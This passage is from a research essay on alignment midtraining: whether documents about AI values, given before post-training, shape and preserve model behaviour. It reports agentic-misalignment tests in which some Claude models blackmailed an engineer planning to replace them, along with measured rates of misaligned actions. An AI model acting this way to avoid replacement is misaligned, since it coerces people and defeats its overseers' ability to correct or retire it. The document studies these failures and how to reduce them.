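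The compression view can't account for the effect of when documents are added to training. One model was trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of these documents spread throughout training, and another on 0.5 billion added at the end. The late documents had a larger effect before post-training but lost more of it afterwards, and the two models ended up about the same. This pattern must therefore come from how gradient descent works.

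The hardest result to explain is that a model given extra text about misaligned AIs throughout pretraining also finished below the one trained on ordinary text, at 21%. The researchers suggest that seeing bad behaviour early makes it easier for post-training to target. Conditional description length can express the same idea, since a model that already has a distinct concept of a misaligned AI should need fewer bits to learn to avoid acting like one. But the same should be true of a model that read this kind of text late, which finished at 43%, so the explanation fits only the first result.

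The test questions also closely resembled the documents, because the researchers had generated about 2,800 documents of each kind for every question. They wrote no documents for another 1,503 questions based on a textbook, and the aligned documents still reduced misaligned choices on those from 40% to 6% before post-training. However, Claude Opus 4.5 had written both sets of questions in the same two-choice format. Post-training removed most of the differences between the models on tests of traits such as narcissism. Documents in which friendly AIs appeared as characters in longer stories improved results on the main test much less.

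OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tried the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy trained on 340 million tokens about aligned AIs, one on the same amount about misaligned AIs, and one on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions, with no safety training. On the original two-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though closer together. In more varied conversations, the aligned and misaligned documents usually helped about equally. On tasks in which the model acted as an agent, neither set made a clear difference on average.

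OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents made alignment failures more salient to the model, which then learned good behaviour more easily during reinforcement learning. This would also explain part of the earlier surprise. The documents had less effect the further a test was from their content, which is the important finding for whether values survive. The model had probably learned something about particular scenarios rather than a broader disposition, which would have shown up in the other tests.

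### Is earlier better?

The case for early training is stronger for specialized knowledge. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens. In some runs, up to 5% of those tokens came from a collection of chemistry texts, symbolic music or mathematical proofs that developers would normally save for fine-tuning. Each collection had 300 million tokens, so at 5% the model saw it about 33 times. They then fine-tuned every model on the same collection until its predictions of new text stopped improving.

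Early exposure lowered the final loss by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. These differences are small, but a model without early exposure needed 1.75 times as much pretraining to do as well on music. Models with early exposure also forgot less general knowledge during fine-tuning, because they had less left to learn.

In a separate experiment on translation from English to Japanese, the benefit of seeing the specialized data early grew from about 2% to 5% as the researchers reduced the share of Japanese in the rest of the pretraining data from 10% to 0.1%. Conditional description length predicts this, because early exposure saves few additional bits if the model already has most of the relevant concepts. For values, this suggests that early training should help most with unusual principles and least with ones that web text already discusses at length.

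A developer's text about values may be too small a collection to benefit from starting early. When Baek and colleagues cut the music collection to 30 million tokens, mixing it in from the start could make the final model worse after long pretraining. Adding it at a rate of 1% during the last 20 billion tokens worked better. They attribute the problem to repetition, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the late schedule repeated the music as much as the lowest early rate they tried, 0.1% of 200 billion tokens. Both come to 200 million tokens of music, or about seven passes through the collection. The compression view doesn't explain why timing still mattered.

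Several of the experiments on values described below used between 3 million and 50 million tokens. Developers can avoid some of this problem by having a model write more documents instead of repeating the same ones. The experiments on music also measured how well a model predicts text, and timing might affect that differently from how it affects the model's behavior.

### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic's work on its own models gives the best evidence about settings and reasons. In tests of agentic misalignment, a model acts as an autonomous agent in a fictional company and learns, for example, that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. Some Claude 4 models then blackmailed the engineer. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, conclude that this came mainly from a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training was conversations without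 tools. When acting as an agent, the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in dramatic stories.

The compression view predicts this if training makes the smallest change consistent with its examples. Conversations without tools fit a rule about every situation and a rule about conversations only equally well. Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse in one scenario when the AI in it had a different name, so part of its good behaviour evidently depended on recognizing itself as Claude.

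The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 scenarios much like the tests, using only replies in which it behaved well. In a second version, they generated the replies with a system prompt that encouraged the model to reason about its ethical obligations, then removed the prompt before training. They also tried conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, where the model had no tools and no unethical action available.

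| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, good actions with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much data resembling the tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. In the last step of producing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to follow its constitution more closely. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

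On the compression view, explanations can favor a general principle over a narrow rule because they add text that only the principle helps predict. Suppose a narrow rule about one kind of test takes 50 bits to specify and a general principle takes 200. If each saves 4 bits per decision over 100 decisions, both save 400 bits, and the narrow rule gives the shorter total description. Now suppose every answer also explains the decision, and the principle shortens each explanation by 5 bits while the narrow rule doesn't shorten it at all. The principle then saves 900 bits, 500 more than the narrow rule, which outweighs the extra 150 bits needed to specify it.

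But the cause may be simpler. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to put its answers to mathematics questions in a box, and tested whether it did the same in other subjects. After training on examples alone, it boxed 10.3% of its answers in those subjects. When every training answer also included a sentence saying that it always puts its final answer in a box, it boxed 94.5%. A model that writes this sentence will tend to box the answer that follows, even if it has stored no deeper principle.

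Even an irrelevant sentence added during training, "This is one question from a larger set of problems," raised the rate substantially, to 62.5%. The researchers can't explain the increase, and description length doesn't account for it because the sentence contains no information about boxes. In a more realistic test, they trained models on advice that showed concern for animals. The models showed more concern on new questions when the training answers kept their ethical reasons than when ordinary practical reasons replaced them. This is evidence that content matters, though some of the benefit in any such experiment could come from a change in style.

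Varying the training settings helped even when the variation seemed superficial. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more complex system prompts to some of the conversations they used for reinforcement learning against harmful requests. Although the tools were never useful for the task, the model improved faster on the agentic tests, by a small but significant amount. The compression view predicts this, since a rule that covers only conversations without tools no longer fits all the data. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios improved behaviour well beyond the domains they trained on. The improvement also persisted under adversarial pressure, which is a different test from more training.

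### Can documents determine which value a model learns?

If two values fit the same examples, the compression view predicts that a model will learn whichever takes fewer additional bits given what it has already stored. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested almost exactly this prediction. A model specification, or spec, is a developer's written account of how its model should behave. The researchers wrote two specs that gave different reasons for the same taste in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One explained the taste by a concern for affordability, and the other by a fondness for American culture.

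Researchers trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, each on documents about a different spec, then fine-tuned both on the same statements about cheese. The first copy came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second became more supportive of pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect, so the cheese examples strengthened the values.

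Suppose a pretrained model assigns each explanation a probability of 1 in 1,000, so that either takes about 10 bits to specify. If the documents raise the probability of the affordability explanation to 1/4, specifying it takes only 2 bits. The cheese examples fit both explanations equally well, so the compression view predicts that the model will adopt affordability, which now takes about 8 fewer bits. Any theory in which earlier training changes a model's expectations would predict the same result, but few findings in this area match a prediction of the compression view so directly.

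Li and colleagues then tried the method on agentic misalignment, using a spec that explained why an AI should accept being replaced. After training on 41 million tokens of documents and then fine-tuning on conversations, the rate of misaligned actions fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning worked nearly as well alone. Matching this without the documents took 10 to 60 times as many fine-tuning examples, depending on the model and on whether the examples included reasoning. With enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents. These results are consistent with the documents supplying information that a model can also learn from examples, though less efficiently.

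They also compared three specs containing the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another added reasons for them, and the third used the same amount of extra text to make the rules more detailed. Both additions made the models behave better. Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own policies to justify a harmful action 20% of the time with the rules alone, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with reasons. On the compression view, reasons should work better when they imply the right answer in many cases, but detailed rules can also work when they cover the cases that matter.

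Later examples can easily overturn what the documents taught. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter that shares out the work fairly or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of text about the charter. After general instruction training, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

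They then repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the AI chose profit over the charter. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In the reverse experiment, a model trained on documents about maximizing profit chose the profitable crew 92% of the time. This fell to 46% with 164 examples favouring the charter.

A good compressor should produce much the same result, even though it looks like a severe failure of the documents. The other 98% of the examples carried no information about which value to prefer, and the 164 that did all favoured profit. Suppose the documents gave the charter a 20-bit advantage, and each conflicting example takes 4 more bits to encode if the model follows the charter. Five such examples would cancel the advantage, and all 164 would provide 656 bits of evidence against the charter. A theory based on the amount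 of data would have predicted the opposite, since the documents contained far more tokens than the 164 examples.

The results for undemonstrated rules were also weak. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples required only five of the charter's seven clauses. Training on the documents made the models follow the other two more often. GLM-4.5-Air's rate rose from 19% to 53%, while Gemma 3 27B improved only from 26% to 37%. The improvement was smaller when the documents described those two clauses but never showed anyone applying them. Five clauses are enough to fit the fine-tuning examples, so the compression view would predict that fine-tuning does little to make the model use the other two, even if the documents made them easy to specify.

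### Reciting a value and acting on it

A model may remember documents about its values without following them. Kutasov and colleagues compared training on documents about Claude's constitution with training on conversations containing the same information, in which a user asks about Claude's values and Claude answers. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution more accurately and made up less. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values, which depend more on behaviour.

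One proposed explanation is that pretraining accustoms a model to absorbing facts from documents, while conversations mostly teach it how to use what it knows. A model trained to answer questions about unfamiliar facts might also learn to make things up. The compression view is compatible with this explanation but did not predict it, because the same information should take about the same number of bits in either format, apart from the bits needed to adapt to the format itself.

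Combining documents about the constitution with stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Few of the stories involved anything like blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. This result conflicts with the poor results for fiction in *Alignment Pretraining*. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's stories described the AI's decisions and the reasons for them, while many of the tokens in the earlier stories were plot and scenery.

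Kutasov and colleagues worried that their models had only memorized the constitution. They found that models with better recall of it also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less, which they take as evidence that the models had partly internalized it. But these models had also trained on different amounts of text, and more text could improve recall and behaviour separately. Two of their other findings suggest that models can recall the constitution without fully internalizing it. Reinforcement learning improved recall without improving scores on open-ended questions, and models described Claude's beliefs differently from their own when asked about each. Even Claude Opus 4.5, from which Richard Weiss recovered a long document about its values, described the two differently.

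The trading experiment shows more clearly that a model can recite a value without acting on it. After training on the 164 conflicting examples, the model could still state the charter's clauses and claimed to prefer following rules to making a profit, about as often as before. Baines and colleagues saw something similar in a Gemma model that reasoned before it answered. It sometimes quoted the charter word for word, used it to narrow down the options, and then chose the cheapest crew. The information had survived but no longer determined the decision, so only asking the model about its values would have missed the change.

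The compression view easily explains how a model can keep the text of a charter while changing how it acts. The text and the original behavior take separate bits, and the conflicting examples made only the bits for the behavior unhelpful for prediction.

### How much survives ordinary fine-tuning?

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) studied concern for animals, a value they chose because most later training would neither reward nor punish it. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 documents that associated good AI assistants with this concern, and another on a similar number of questions and answers that expressed it. They then fine-tuned both models on ordinary instructions and tested them with 26 questions about farming, wildlife, research and other subjects.

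| Training on ordinary instructions | Documents | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents had a large initial advantage, but most of it disappeared after training on 2,500 ordinary examples, and after 5,000 the difference was not statistically significant. The initial comparison was not a fair test of format, because the document model had trained on 5.12 million tokens about animals and the other model on only 0.19 million. The second figure is so much smaller because that model's training counted only the answers.

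The scores are also hard to interpret as a simple measure of forgetting. The second model's score for concern about animals rose as it trained on instructions unrelated to animals. In another experiment, ordinary fine-tuning raised a base model's score from about 10% to between 17% and 20%, so the test partly measures how well a model answers questions. The documents never mentioned humans but also made models more compassionate toward them, and that difference was still significant after ordinary fine-tuning.

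The table compares the later training in these experiments. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model from the Haiku family on documents about the constitution before reinforcement learning. De la Fuente and Conmy's result, described earlier, is for the Qwen3-32B models that Li and colleagues had trained.

| Study | Later training | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| *Alignment Pretraining* | 4 billion tokens of varied conversations, then 270,000 preference pairs | 9% misaligned choices, against 34% without the documents |
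| Kutasov and colleagues | Reinforcement learning on harmful requests | The advantage from the documents persisted |
| de la Fuente and Conmy | Generic instructions with the model's own answers | At worst, 61% of the improvement with documents and 12% without |
| OpenAI | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning | A small effect on similar questions, and little on agentic tasks |
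| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | 5,000 ordinary instructions | No significant advantage over questions and answers |
| Baines and colleagues | General instructions, then 8,192 examples with 2% in conflict | Followed the charter 13% of the time |

The length of the later training doesn't explain these results. The model in *Alignment Pretraining* was trained on by far the most conversations of any whose size is listed, and it kept about two thirds of its advantage, whereas the advantage from the documents about animals nearly disappeared after 5,000 examples. The ratio of documents to later training doesn't explain the results either. The version trained on documents only at the end had 0.5 billion tokens of them, followed by about 4 billion tokens of conversations. The animal study used 5.12 million tokens of documents, and even if the ordinary instructions averaged 200 tokens each, 5,000 of them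 would total only 1 million. The value with more documents relative to later training faded more, contrary to a theory based on dataset sizes.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the order of training matters, because they added their documents to a model after its instruction training, while *Alignment Pretraining* started from base models. That may explain part of the contrast, but OpenAI also added documents before post-training and saw most of the effect fade. The behavior rewarded in later training probably matters too. Reinforcement learning on harmful requests supports the values in Claude's constitution, so the Anthropic result shows that the two kinds of training work together. It is weaker evidence that the values would survive months of training on code.

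The method of later training can also change the outcome. In a related experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced concern for animals, while reinforcement learning from AI feedback did not. When Baines and colleagues trained a Gemma model on the ambiguous trading examples, documents about the charter raised its preference for the charter by 34 percentage points with supervised fine-tuning but only 8 with reinforcement learning. These results don't contradict each other, because Baines and colleagues meant both methods to bring out the value rather than leave it alone.

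The compression view fits most of this table after the fact, but the results would have been hard to predict from it. It can explain why one model lost its concern for animals by saying that fitting the new data didn't require that concern, and why another model kept it by saying that nothing in the new data favoured removing it. The view makes a definite prediction only for the trading experiment, where the later examples clearly favoured one rule over another.

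### Replaying earlier examples

Developers can keep a value in use by mixing examples of it into later training, a form of replay. Researchers usually replay general pretraining text instead to protect a model's general abilities, as in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025).

Replay can also help with the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained models with 150 million parameters on web text and then on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. Mixing web text into the second stage improved the models' predictions on the new subject as much as having up to 1.87 times more data about it. The benefit was greatest when pretraining had included little of that subject. In one experiment with code, it disappeared when three quarters of the code appeared during pretraining. Replay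 may work here by limiting overfitting, since a shorter description of the new data alone would not need to include unrelated web text.

Replaying general text does not by itself protect a particular value. When de la Fuente and Conmy taught Qwen3-32B to see its own existence as impermanent, its score on a difficult science test fell. They then tried adding the original model's answers to generic instructions to the training data. When they mixed these answers in from the start, the model recovered most of its lost ability and kept the new value. When they added the same kind of data afterwards, the ability returned but the value faded. The total content was similar, but in the second schedule the model kept training after it had stopped seeing examples of the value. This is another case where order matters and compression alone doesn't explain the result.

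To preserve a value, then, a developer should replay examples of the value itself. The compression view predicts that this will work, because the value again saves bits on the data the model is currently learning. Replay also works in the simple model used earlier, where 10,000 customer emails weakened a general habit of refusal and cut refusals of dangerous requests from 88% to 28%. If one dangerous request with a refusal is added for every 100 emails, spread evenly through the training, that rate dips to about 76% and then recovers to about 86%, while refusals of ordinary emails fall from 1.8% to 0.2%.

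From those 100 examples, the model can learn to separate dangerous requests from ordinary ones, which it could not learn from the emails alone. A real model would need examples of many kinds of danger, and it might still learn a narrower rule than the developer wanted. The larger practical difficulty is that whoever does the later training has to include the examples. A developer can arrange this for its own models and for customers who fine-tune through its service, but it loses that control once it releases the weights.
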